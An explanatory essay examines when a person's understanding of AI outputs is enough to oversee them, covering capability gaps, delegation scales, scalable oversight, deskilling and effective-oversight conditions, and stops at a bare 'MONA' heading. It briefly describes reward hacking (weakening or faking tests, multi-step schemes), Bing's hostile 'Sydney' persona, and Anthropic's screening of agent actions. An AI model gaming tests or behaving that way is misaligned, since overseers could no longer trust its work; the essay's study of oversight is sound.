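# When human understanding of AI outputs is enough for safe collaboration, and when it stops being enough

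## Working with an AI model and checking what it produces

People who work with an artificial intelligence (AI) model usually ask it for an answer, a program, a proof or a plan, and then decide whether to use it. That decision is a safety check, often the last one before a mistake takes effect, and it works only if the person can tell good output from bad. Almost anyone can do this for simple requests. But models are now better than many of their users at some of the tasks they are given, and AI safety researchers have been asking how well the check still works.

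Suppose a programmer maintains a shop's billing system for monthly subscriptions. Customers who signed up on the 31st get no bill in months with thirty days. She describes the fault to a model, which returns about twenty changed lines. She reads them, runs the tests and accepts the change.

If she could have written those lines herself, she reads them with her own idea of what they should do, and she knows the usual mistake in this kind of fix. If the program finds each billing date by adding a month to the previous one, a customer who pays on 31 January moves to 28 February and then stays on the 28th. The program should count from the sign-up date instead. She will probably spot this flaw if the model's version has it, because she had the problem in mind before she started reading.

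A different fault might be that the system sometimes charges a customer twice, when two servers handle the same account at the same moment. The model proposes giving every charge a unique key and having the database refuse any key it already holds. The programmer has never built such a scheme and would not have thought of it, but she can follow it, and each line does what the accompanying note describes. She will find it much harder to notice what is missing, because nothing on the screen points to it. If a server stores the key and then crashes before it sends the charge, the database refuses the retry and the customer never pays.

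Finally, a programmer who knows no cryptography has the model rewrite the code that encrypts customers' card details. She can't write the change herself or follow it. The tests pass and the shop still works, but that would also be true if the encryption were badly flawed. She approves the change based on the tests and on how well the model has done before.

In each case, the project's history records that a model wrote a change and an engineer approved it. The cases differ in the capability gap, which is the difference in ability at a task between the system that produces the work and the overseer who judges it. Here the overseer is the engineer, but a team or another model can also fill the role. It is harder than it looks to say exactly what the engineer must understand for her approval to count as a check.

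### The models and how developers train them

The AI model in this exchange is a foundation model, a large neural network that a developer trains on a broad body of text, code and often images, and then adapts to many uses. Claude, GPT and Gemini are examples. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts its data well. Nobody writes the model's behaviour as rules, so even the developer cannot look up why it produced a particular line of code.

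An agent is a foundation model that uses tools in a loop. It takes in the state of a task, picks an action such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result and repeats this until it finishes or stops. After a single request, a coding agent could search the billing system for the fault, edit the code and run the tests. Anthropic, which develops Claude, analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so the people best able to check the work also had more of it to check each time.

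Predicting text does not by itself make a model helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of getting there. People compare two outputs, A and B, for the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each output a score r. In the usual formulation, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

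P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one leads by two points, the chance that the rater prefers it is about 88%. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its outputs earn higher scores, but a flaw that raters cannot see does not lower the score. Human judgement is used twice, first when raters shape the model and again when a user decides whether to accept its work.

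Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The measure doesn't have to come from human ratings. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests can get the reward by fixing the program or by weakening the tests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists incomplete implementations and faked tests among the faults that researchers are less likely to catch when they lose track of what their models have written.

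To measure how often a person catches such faults, an experimenter has to score both the model's output and the person's judgement against ground truth, the answer known to be correct. For an exam question, this is the answer key. For the billing fix, it would be a full account of how the system should behave on every date, which no one at the shop has written. Studies of oversight therefore mostly use tasks with a settled answer, but in ordinary work the overseer has to decide without one.

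### From collaborative use to delegation

The programmer's exchange with the model is collaborative use, in which the model produces something and a person decides whether and how to use it. In delegation, the model completes most of the task, and its steps take effect without a person reviewing each one. Much work falls between the two. Anthropic (2026) classed 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as augmentation, where the person and the model work on the task together, and 45% as automation, where the person hands the task over.

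*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, offers a finer scale. It lists over sixty tasks in AI research and development and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current models automate it. O\*NET is a database that describes about a thousand American jobs and their tasks. Epoch AI, the research group behind the paper, tracks AI progress and wanted a similar but much more detailed resource for AI research and development.

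| Level | What the model does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Adds nothing | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, ideas or polishing text | Works much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
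| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves outputs |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task end to end | Little or nothing |

Delegation begins at about level 4, but only level 2 requires the person to review everything. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a task can count as one the model "leads" without anyone understanding the result, because the definition requires only supervision, correction and approval. A programmer who approves encryption code she cannot read would meet this definition.

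Anthropic has applied the scale to its own research and development. In the primary account, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Bodkin and colleagues report that as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of that work and more than 90% is at "AI collaborates" (level 3) or higher. A Reuters story published by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), adds that Claude was fully autonomous in none of the work measured. More than 64% was therefore at level 3, so a person still usually made the decisions. But the share that Claude leads has risen quickly, from 1% in March, according to Reuters.

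In *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Anthropic was therefore measuring itself, with its own model as the judge, on a scale whose inventors call their own ratings "quite subjective". The broad picture is believable, but it would be hard to defend a share of 26% over one of, say, 20%.

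The same release gives an idea of how oversight works once delegation is routine. KSL reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic system screens every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another system reviews finished work. According to IT之家, it flags some 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. AI now writes three quarters or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so people at these companies could hardly read everything even if they were able to judge all of it.

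### How models compare with experts

Whether people can judge a model's output depends partly on how good the model is. GPQA is a widely used benchmark of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that experts with doctorates score roughly 65%. When the benchmark came out in late 2023, the best result with GPT-4 was 39%. By 2026 the leading model scored about 94%.

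As a rough calculation, suppose an expert checks a model by working out each answer alone. The expert gets 65% of questions right, the model gets 94% right, and their mistakes are independent. The expert is then right and the model wrong on about 4% of questions (0.65 × 0.06), while the model is right and the expert wrong on about 33% (0.94 × 0.35). When only one of them is right, it is the model roughly eight times out of nine. An expert who overruled the model at every disagreement would reject far more correct answers than wrong ones.

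The article concedes that the comparison is "not perfectly clean", and there are good reasons to doubt it further. Answering a question is a different task from judging someone else's answer, and a chemist may well spot an error in a derivation she could not have produced. Exam questions also come with a settled answer and all the information needed to reach it, whereas most work has neither. Epoch AI similarly criticizes the benchmarks used to forecast the automation of AI research, because fine-tuning one small model is very different from coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

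The benchmark shows that, on some well-defined questions, the best models outperform most of the specialists who might check them, but it doesn't measure how they compare on long, loosely specified jobs. The capability gap depends on the task and the overseer. A programmer can know much more than a model about what her customers need and much less about cryptography, and a single change to the code can require both.

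### Scalable oversight

Researchers anticipated this problem well before models reached such scores. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and colleagues, included it under the name scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues summarise the paper's definition as the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight effectively to align a model during training, that is, to get it to behave as people intend. On this account, people's time was scarce. A rater can look at only a small part of what a model does, so the training method has to make good use of each judgement.

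Samuel Bowman and colleagues gave the term a different emphasis in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), where they wrote of supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". This drops an assumption that the earlier wording left in place, that a person who takes the time to check an output will be able to judge it. The programmer can meet either difficulty. If five hundred fixes to billing dates arrive in a day, she knows enough to judge them but has too little time. She could spend a whole week on the encryption code and still be unable to judge it.

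Scalable oversight is now the common name for methods meant to let overseers supervise systems that outperform them at the task, usually by giving the overseer AI help. Bodkin and colleagues see progress in limited settings but know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models how the chance of successful oversight depends on the abilities of the overseer and the system being overseen, but AI models filled both roles.

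Even the companies that build AI models don't yet know whether people can keep up with them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for AI research, partly because existing data cannot show whether the ability to oversee that research will keep pace as it accelerates. Most people who work with a model have no special method for checking its output. They read it and use it if they feel they understand it. Does that understanding keep the work safe as the gap between the model's abilities and their own grows?

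## What it means to understand an output

Whether understanding keeps the work safe depends on what the person has understood. *Machine understanding* (2026) treats an AI system's understanding as a relation between the system and a target, so a claim that the system understands is vague until someone names the target. The same applies to people. Someone deciding whether to use an output may understand what it says, why it is correct, why the model produced it, or what will happen if they act on it.

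Suppose a hospital doctor asks a model how much enoxaparin, a blood thinner, to give an 84-year-old man with a clot in his leg. The model recommends 70 mg under the skin once a day. The man weighs 70 kg, and the usual treatment is 1 mg per kilogram twice a day. But the kidneys clear this drug, and his kidneys work so poorly that two injections a day would make it build up in his blood, so the model's once-daily dose is right for him.

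A nurse in her first week can read a model's order for an injection and know exactly what to inject. She may still not know why it is given once a day, where the model got the dose, or what the injection could do to this patient.

Suppose a model halves the daily dose of a kidney-cleared drug for a man whose kidneys are failing. A pharmacologist who is told of the change can explain why it is right, but she hasn't seen the order, so she can't say how many milligrams it is for.

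An engineer who maintains the software finds in its logs that the model copied the dose from a letter about the man's last hospital stay. The engineer can't see the prescription itself in the logs, so he knows where the dose came from but not what it is or whether it is safe.

The manager of a ward's medicines system knows that it schedules every new daily injection to start at eight the next morning and doesn't account for doses already given in the emergency department. The manager can therefore predict, without seeing the order, that a patient who had the injection there at three in the morning will get another five hours later.

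These kinds of knowledge protect against different mistakes. The doctor has to know why a dose is correct to be able to reject a wrong one. Knowing how the model arrived at the dose matters mostly for other patients. A dose of 70 mg once a day is right for this man even if the model copied it from an old letter, but a model that copies old letters will eventually harm someone whose kidneys have got worse since the letter was written. And a correct dose can still do harm if it is given only five hours after the last one.

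People can catch some errors from their effects alone, provided the effects are visible before any harm is done. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) describes a user of AI coding tools who understood very little of the generated code but noticed that it had dropped a constraint on currency, because fractional values showed up when the program ran. Another user missed defects in the code's structure.

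*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, has a similar list of what overseers should be aware of, including a system's processes, outputs and risks. It adds the ways overseers can intervene. For example, a doctor who foresees the eight o'clock injection also has to know how to stop it.

### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, argue that overseers need a minimum level of understanding, and that current approaches to transparency, user control and training don't define it. They start from what they call the capability–comprehension gap. People perform better with AI help, while their mental models of the task, their working knowledge of how its parts depend on each other, get worse.

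The Cognitive Integrity Threshold is the "minimum viable level of task-relevant understanding" that a person must keep, in a given field or role, for her oversight to mean anything. Below it she can still approve and reject outputs, but only as a formality. Lin and colleagues make four claims:

1. Comprehension deteriorates when people have no occasion to reason actively.
2. Oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of declining in proportion.
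3. A human in the loop is not enough unless that person can recover an understanding of the task when something goes wrong.
4. Whether people can recover it depends on the design of the interface and on support from the institution, and transparency alone won't provide it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop helps only if that person "can independently see into the loop", which is close to the third claim.

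A second, more practical definition sets the threshold at the level of understanding a person needs to sustain three capacities. Verification means establishing that an output is correct, with or without understanding why, although Lin and colleagues use the term more narrowly for the ability to find unsupported steps and contradictions in fluent text. Reconstruction means working out the reasons for an output and the assumptions behind it without the model's help. The doctor can do this if she can derive the dose of 70 mg once a day from the man's weight and kidney function, and knows that the answer may change if the laboratory result is out of date. Boundary awareness means knowing when a task is beyond what one can judge. If the man also has a mechanical heart valve, she may need to stop and call a cardiologist.

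Lin and colleagues claim that strength in one capacity cannot make up for failure in another, but they give little argument for this. The claim seems too strong for a single person. A programmer who can't read encryption code, but knows she can't and always sends it to a cryptographer, is not a danger to anyone. The claim is more plausible for the whole group checking an output, because someone in the group has to be able to check the encryption code.

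The paper is also unclear about what the person must reconstruct. In some passages it is the causal structure of the task, and in others it is the system's logic or intent. A doctor can work out why a dose is correct, but nobody can fully work out why a large neural network produced it. If the threshold required the latter, every overseer would already be below it. The abstract also says that the threshold "does not require full reasoning reconstruction". The threshold makes most sense as a requirement that the overseer can reconstruct the main reasons for the answer, even without knowing how the model produced it.

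### How finished answers weaken understanding

Lin and colleagues propose that experts normally build and update their model of a task as they decide which assumptions matter, look for missing evidence and think through how a solution could fail. On their account, an expert who receives a finished answer only has to judge whether it looks plausible, so she skips the steps at which she would have stated a constraint or tried an awkward case.

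Fluent writing also leads a user to stop checking when the answer sounds right, before she has tested it against a counterexample. Her unexamined assumptions accumulate as what Lin and colleagues call cognitive debt, and she discovers them only when something breaks and she has to explain it. They attribute this to a lack of practice on the job rather than laziness, and she may be as conscientious as ever. A more accurate model could make the problem worse, since she would see fewer errors to learn from.

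*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) provides some evidence for the central step. Participants read code with AI help and then took a quiz without it. The help increased their workload, regardless of the size of the code or their experience, because they had to manage the exchange with the AI as well as follow the code. The quiz then took more effort too. The researchers think the AI had probably cut short the tracing by which people build a stable mental model, though more effort in a quiz is only indirect evidence for that. Participants also described actively checking the AI's output against the code, so if their understanding suffered, passive acceptance can't be the whole reason.

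### Automation bias, complacency and deskilling

Research on automation has named several ways people fail to catch a machine's mistakes. To see how these failures differ from falling below the threshold, suppose the model had recommended 70 mg twice a day, a dangerous order for this patient.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation with too little checking. It can affect even people who understand the output well enough to see that it is wrong. For example, a kidney specialist might read a model's incorrect order with the laboratory result in front of her and sign it because the model is usually right. If asked the next morning, she would immediately explain what was wrong with it.

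Complacency is reduced monitoring of automation that has been working well. For example, a pharmacist is assigned to review a model's orders every afternoon, but after a spring without errors she reviews them only once a week. She still checks every order carefully when she reviews them, so she does find the next error, but she finds it four days late.

Deskilling usually means losing the ability to do a task by hand. An older doctor, for example, may have forgotten the formula for estimating kidney function and be unable to calculate a drug's dose himself. But he still knows that patients with failing kidneys need less of the drug, and he reads every order, so he sends back one that prescribes too much.

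A junior doctor could have none of these problems and still be below the threshold. She trained with the model, so she hasn't lost any skills. She reads every order carefully and is suspicious of them all. But nobody has taught her that the kidneys clear this drug, so she sees no reason to object.

Lin and colleagues care about these distinctions because the remedies differ. A warning might have made the specialist think again, and an alert might have brought the pharmacist back to her list. The junior doctor needs to learn how the drug works. Practising the manual task isn't always the right remedy either. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites simulator research in which pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires, so training only their manual control would miss the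 larger loss.

### Collapse or gradual decline

Lin and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a curve of human understanding that falls as people delegate more, until it crosses a horizontal line into "empty oversight". The curve is a sketch, not based on data. Their second claim is that oversight fails abruptly once understanding has fallen far enough. The closest formal models instead describe an abrupt loss of understanding itself.

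Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, models a person's competence ι, meaning how well she performs with the tool taken away, and her reliance x, the chance that she hands any given step to the tool. Competence changes at the rate

dι/dt = r(1 − x)(ι_max − ι) − μxι.

A user's competence grows at a rate set by the constant r as she does steps herself, and decays at a rate set by μ as she hands steps to the tool. Its ceiling, ι_max, depends on how much of the tool's working she can reconstruct. A further equation makes reliance rise sharply once competence falls below a critical level, so low competence and high reliance reinforce each other. With Krakauer's baseline settings, competence collapses when the tool's availability passes about 87% of the maximum, and it doesn't recover until availability falls to about 38%.

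The predicted collapse follows from the model's assumptions, especially the sharp rise in reliance. Krakauer grades the evidence for each part of the model and finds only correlational support for the idea that people settle into one of two stable states. The same model predicts a continuous decline if the skill is hard enough to acquire and maintain. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) also relies on equations to derive a "minimum viable capability" below which skill is lost.

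In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) argue that the tipping point depends on the AI's ability. In their simulations, people keep more than 80% of their capability as long as the AI scores below 80% of an expert's level. They keep 59% when the AI reaches 85%, and 16% when it reaches 90%. To test the model, Park and colleagues fitted it to the average mathematics score in PISA, an international school test, which fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. The model fits the seven data points better than a straight line and slightly better than a smooth logistic curve.

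That is weak support for a collapse. A 5.6% drop over two decades falls on the part of the curve where threshold and gradual models look much alike, and the researchers measured delegation by the spread of smartphones and mobile internet. They estimate that GPT-4 had reached 86% in March 2023, so if the threshold model is right, the collapse should eventually show up in data on people who rely heavily on AI.

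Experiments with failing automation have found milder effects. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. Half had automation that highlighted conflicts (aircraft that might come too close to each other), and the rest had automation that resolved conflicts itself by moving the aircraft apart. In both groups, the automation missed six of thirty conflicts. Students whose automation resolved conflicts itself took about 12 seconds longer to resolve the missed ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they resolved.

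The experimental sessions totaled only ninety minutes, which is hardly long enough for anyone to lose an understanding of the task, so a collapse after years of use is still possible. The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that experiments comparing levels of automation can predict performance in complex workplaces.

*How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?*, a large study, did find a threshold, though in reading. Its 3,534 high school participants took a test of background knowledge and then a comprehension test on ecology. Knowing more was weakly associated with better comprehension below a certain level of knowledge (a coefficient of 0.18) and strongly associated above it (0.81). A student who gradually forgot what she knew would therefore lose most of her comprehension before she reached the threshold, and her decline would then level off. Lin and colleagues predict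 the opposite order, in which oversight holds up until the threshold and then fails.

Other proposed thresholds have lacked support when researchers re-examined the data. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* reanalysed two studies with three methods and found no compelling evidence for a threshold in the relationship between the two traits. Its authors warn that such hypotheses tend to overgeneralise from small samples.

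A gradual decline in understanding is at least as likely as a collapse, but an organisation might not be able to tell the difference. While the model's outputs are good, a reviewer with half her former understanding approves the same work she did before. The loss becomes visible when she first misses a bad output she would once have caught, and it will look sudden even if it took years.

### Setting a minimum for a task

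Lin and colleagues intend the threshold to differ by field, role and type of deployment. Software developers need not remember syntax, but they should be able to reason about how a system can fail and about its invariants, the conditions that must always hold, such as no customer being charged twice for the same month. Doctors should be able to list possible diagnoses, spot contradictions and recognise when to escalate a case. These are sensible descriptions of what people should know, but they don't specify how much understanding is enough, and the paper offers no way to work that out.

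Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they ask whether patients know enough to make an informed choice. *Common methods of measuring ‘informed choice’ in screening participation* finds no robust criteria for how many correct answers amount to adequate knowledge and calls the choice of cut-off "inherently subjective". Some studies use the median score of their own participants, which would put about half of any group below the cut-off, however much they all knew. *An adapted instrument to assess informed consent comprehension among youth and parents* suggests that people should probably understand more when the risks are higher, so setting the right level requires judging the situation.

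Gan and Gan avoid some of this by starting from one specified error. An organisation decides how often its staff must catch that error without their usual automated checker, and can then measure whether they do. The result is a probability, with no natural point at which oversight stops being real. It depends on the reviewers' understanding and on how much sound work they are willing to flag by mistake. In a numerical illustration, staff who wrongly flag 5% of sound work catch 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails. With the same skill, they could catch 50.6% if they were willing to wrongly flag 20%.

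A single threshold of understanding for each role looks too coarse, because the same engineer might catch nearly every mistake in how a billing system handles monthly dates and almost none in its encryption code. Setting a minimum catch rate for each serious kind of error is more workable, but someone still has to decide how many misses are tolerable.

### When people misjudge what they can judge

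A minimum for each kind of error helps only if people notice when they have moved to work they can't judge. The encryption code at least looks unfamiliar to the programmer. The scheme to prevent double charges is more dangerous because she can follow every line and may not suspect that she is missing anything.

*Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) describes professional domain drift, in which people use a model's help to extend their judgement into neighbouring fields they can't adequately evaluate. The work still feels familiar and seems to be part of their job, so asking them to be careful outside their expertise may have no effect.

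Several findings suggest that AI help makes people worse at assessing themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports an experiment in which assistance raised people's scores by about 3 points, while they overestimated their performance by about 4. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners tend to overestimate their understanding when they practise with support they won't have in the test. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes people mistaking information from an external system for their own competence. These findings don't directly measure whether professionals notice when they are working outside their field, but they give little reason to rely on it.

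Yang and Ma propose giving the model a profile of the fields in which the user is strong, mixed or weak, so that the model can decide when to add warnings. In their pilot, which had no human participants, they gave models exam questions together with the profile of a specialist in language technology. In the main results, the model added warnings to 1 of 30 questions on computing, where the specialist was strong, and to all 30 on medicine and law, where the specialist was weak.

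Yang and Ma expect drift to happen in the mixed fields, where the warnings were erratic, appearing on 22 of 30 questions in psychology, 4 in formal logic and 1 in econometrics. They interpret this as sensitivity to how closely a question matches the user's expertise. But a language specialist drifting into econometrics would have had no more warning than in her own field.

The profile also relies on people describing their own limits, and people who misjudge those limits will describe them wrongly. Yang and Ma include a check that compares the stated profile with the question. They also propose tracking how reliably a person evaluates outputs over many sessions, but they have not yet tested this.

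## The argument that collaboration is safe if the person understands the output

Suppose a person does know her limits and adopts only what she understands. The case that this makes her work with a model safe rests on five premises, which people rarely spell out:

1. A model's output has no effect until a person adopts it.
2. The person understands the output.
3. Someone who understands a harmful output will see the harm.
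4. That person is free to reject the output and willing to do so.
5. Outputs that are each acceptable are also acceptable together.

If all five hold, someone stops every harmful output before it takes effect. This includes accidents, such as the billing fix that loses a charge when a server crashes, and harmful outputs from misaligned models, which pursue something other than what people intended. The argument doesn't depend on why an output is harmful, so it would work even against a model that was trying to do damage. That is much of its appeal, because nobody can yet determine a large model's aims by inspecting the billions of numbers inside it.

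Understanding the output offers no protection when the user has bad aims. A thief who asks for a program to copy card numbers may understand perfectly what it does and the harm it causes, and run it for that reason. Stopping him takes other safeguards, such as a model that refuses the request.

### Cyborgism

The LessWrong post *Cyborgism* (NicholasKees and janus, 2023) gave the fullest early case for working this way. It proposed using base models to speed up AI alignment research without building autonomous agents. Base models are networks trained only to predict text, before any RLHF.

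They argued that a base model has no goal. It continues whatever document it receives, and a small change in the opening can completely change the continuation. Its user supplies all the direction, and the model extends her thinking. She is in control, they wrote, because "the human is the only one steering". An agent, by contrast, has preferences that pull its work in one direction, and its user can't inspect them because they are hidden in a neural network.

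janus built a tool called Loom for this purpose. It generates several continuations of a text at once and arranges them as branches of a tree. The user picks a branch, edits it if she likes and generates again, usually within a paragraph. janus worked like this with GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, choosing from batches that ranged from fewer than five continuations to a hundred or more, and wrote very little by hand.

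A commenter objected that the model also steers, within every passage it writes. Rough arithmetic supports this. A user who picks one of eight continuations makes the equivalent of three yes-or-no choices (log₂ 8 = 3), and one who picks from a hundred makes fewer than seven. By the usual estimates of how predictable English is, writing a hundred-word paragraph involves several hundred such choices, so the user decides only a small part of what the text says.

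Small choices can still set the direction, especially over a long document, and janus's longest branch ran to about 300 pages. The commenter also agreed that the method could strengthen human agency for a decade or more. But unless the user writes a continuation herself, she can choose only from the model's continuations, and she may never notice if they all leave out an idea.

Another commenter thought the most fundamental problem was that nobody knew how to tell whether a person remains in control of the combined system. The reply agreed that this was important and needed an answer, since the whole point was to keep the person fully in control. The post had already listed a formal account of agency as future work, and warned against relying entirely on researchers' good judgement in the meantime. One participant expected failure to look more like the person and the AI developing a goal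 that neither had alone than like a machine taking over.

According to *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), two programmes for AI safety researchers took up the idea that year. NicholasKees and janus admitted that the evidence it worked was mostly anecdotal. They also saw that trying to make a tool more useful tends to make it more autonomous. A missile is more accurate when an onboard computer aims it, and a record of someone's choices gives a developer the data needed to automate those choices.

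Most products have since moved in that direction. Developers now train models to act as agents, and in the coding sessions that Anthropic analysed, Claude made most of the decisions about how to do the work. The human no longer directs the work alone in ordinary use, so the case for safety has to rest on the person's decision to accept or reject the model's output.

### Effects before anyone adopts the output

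The premise that an output has no effect until a person adopts it is false by definition for delegation. It is nearly true for collaborative use, except that the person has already seen the output when she decides whether to adopt it.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge who sees a computer's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A high estimate makes the judge more likely to agree with it, because it draws her attention to the facts that fit it. Even if she decides to disregard the estimate, she could still read the case more harshly than she would have without it.

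People who work closely with a model may lose all critical distance from it. A commenter on *Cyborgism* described a state with no barrier between the generated text and one's own thoughts. janus knew the feeling and had designed interfaces to encourage it. But janus also found that seeing several continuations side by side helped counter it, because this showed how arbitrary each one was.

An output can also spread without anyone adopting it as an answer. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became volatile or hostile. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) report in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, easily fall into the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting. They consider the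 actual harm small.

The judge can partly remedy this by forming her own view before she sees the score. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that making people think about a case first reduces the influence of the machine's answer, although people like systems that do this less. The premise is stronger for most code, which does nothing until someone runs it, and weakest for advice and argument, which affect people as they read them.

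### Understanding an output and seeing its harm

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the grandmaster Lee Sedol that baffled top players and looked like a blunder. After the game they recognised Move 37 as brilliant. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses it as evidence that reinforcement learning can find strategies that even the best human experts don't understand. The rules of Go determine who wins, so the result of the game can show whether a strange move was good. Most work has no comparable rule for judging success. A strange plan might be a discovery or might exploit a flaw in the developer's reward, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people can always tell which.

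A defender of the argument can reply that the person should follow a rule of adopting only outputs she understands. This saves the argument, but she would have to give up the model's best unexpected ideas. The rule also requires people to notice when they have stopped understanding, which they don't do reliably.

The argument works only if "understanding" always means knowing what will happen when someone acts on the output. That kind of understanding reveals harm almost by definition, but people seldom understand a model's work that well. Often they know only what the output says, as the new nurse did with the enoxaparin order, and that won't protect anyone. The argument sounds more convincing than it should because the two kinds of understanding can feel much the same.

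Even an overseer who is more able than the model can miss the harm, because she may lack a fact that the output doesn't show. A fine editor reading a beginner's short story can't tell from the page whether he copied it from an obscure magazine. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, states the problem formally. Agent A takes an action y, and overseer B gives it a reward B(y). Maximising the reward amounts to doing what B wants only if B(y) is an efficient estimate of the action's true value relative to A, which means roughly that A knows nothing relevant that the estimate leaves out. The editor's estimate fails this test because the beginner knows whether he copied the story and she doesn't.

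*Informed oversight*, an article available on LessWrong, considers letting the overseer see the AI's thought processes as well as its action, so that the overseer can use everything the AI knows. The overseer would then have to understand something about how the AI works inside, which is hard when the AI is a large neural network. In practice, the overseer can ask for sources, test results and a record of the steps, which will expose many hidden facts. People still miss errors in work that looks convincing, so the premise is more likely to hold for experts on familiar tasks than in general.

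### Freedom and willingness to refuse

A person who sees the harm still has to stop it. Sterz and colleagues argue that human oversight is effective at reducing risk if and only if the overseer meets four conditions. The programmer at the shop could fail to meet any one of them.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the programmer could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that makes a real difference to the system or its effects | She can click "reject", but the change goes live at midnight anyway |
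| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | She doesn't know that a crash can lose a charge |
| Self-control | The ability to choose a course of action and follow it through | She has been awake for twenty hours and can't concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce risks while giving other interests suitable weight | Her bonus depends on how many changes she approves |

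Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Understanding provides only epistemic access. They call an option such as the engineer's useless reject button a pseudo-option. On their account, she isn't responsible for a change she could not have stopped, even if the project's history lists her as the approver.

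A measure that improves oversight in one way can weaken it in another. People tend to pay more attention when they expect to explain their decisions, but an overseer who must file a report every time she overrules the system may let a doubtful output through to avoid filing one. A hiring manager who also has to guard against unfair rankings faces a conflict between the two roles if the only fair correction is to interview people who look less suitable on paper.

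The conditions may also affect each other. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those with a meaningful choice. The experiment measured how knowledgeable people felt, which may differ from what they knew. Still, a nominal overseer who feels ignorant and uninvolved has little reason to look closely.

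Employers can make this premise more likely to hold without any advance in AI. They can give reviewers real authority to stop a change, allow them enough time and stop paying them by the number of approvals. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the work motivating and satisfying, which should make good intentions more likely, though it concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. How much causal power or knowledge is enough in a given job is still an open question, which Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave unanswered.

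### Acceptable steps that add up to an unacceptable plan

Suppose three changes to the shop's billing system arrive in the same month. One lets support staff issue refunds of up to £50 without a second signature. Another lets customers change the bank account for refunds without confirming by email. The last deletes activity logs after a week to save storage. An engineer could fully understand each change and have good reason to accept it. Together, though, the changes let someone who breaks into a customer's account send refunds to his own bank account, and the logs of what he did are deleted after a week.

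Changes can combine dangerously without anyone planning it. A reviewer could look for these combinations, but a hundred changes contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. She can shorten the search by asking what the whole system now allows, though that takes far more understanding than approving a single change.

Training can also teach a model to pursue a harmful plan one acceptable step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues use the term multi-step reward hacking for an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the high reward but insufficient alone. They distinguish this from a single undesired action that earns a high reward by itself. In the multi-step case, an early step can interfere with the evaluation of a later one.

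### MONA

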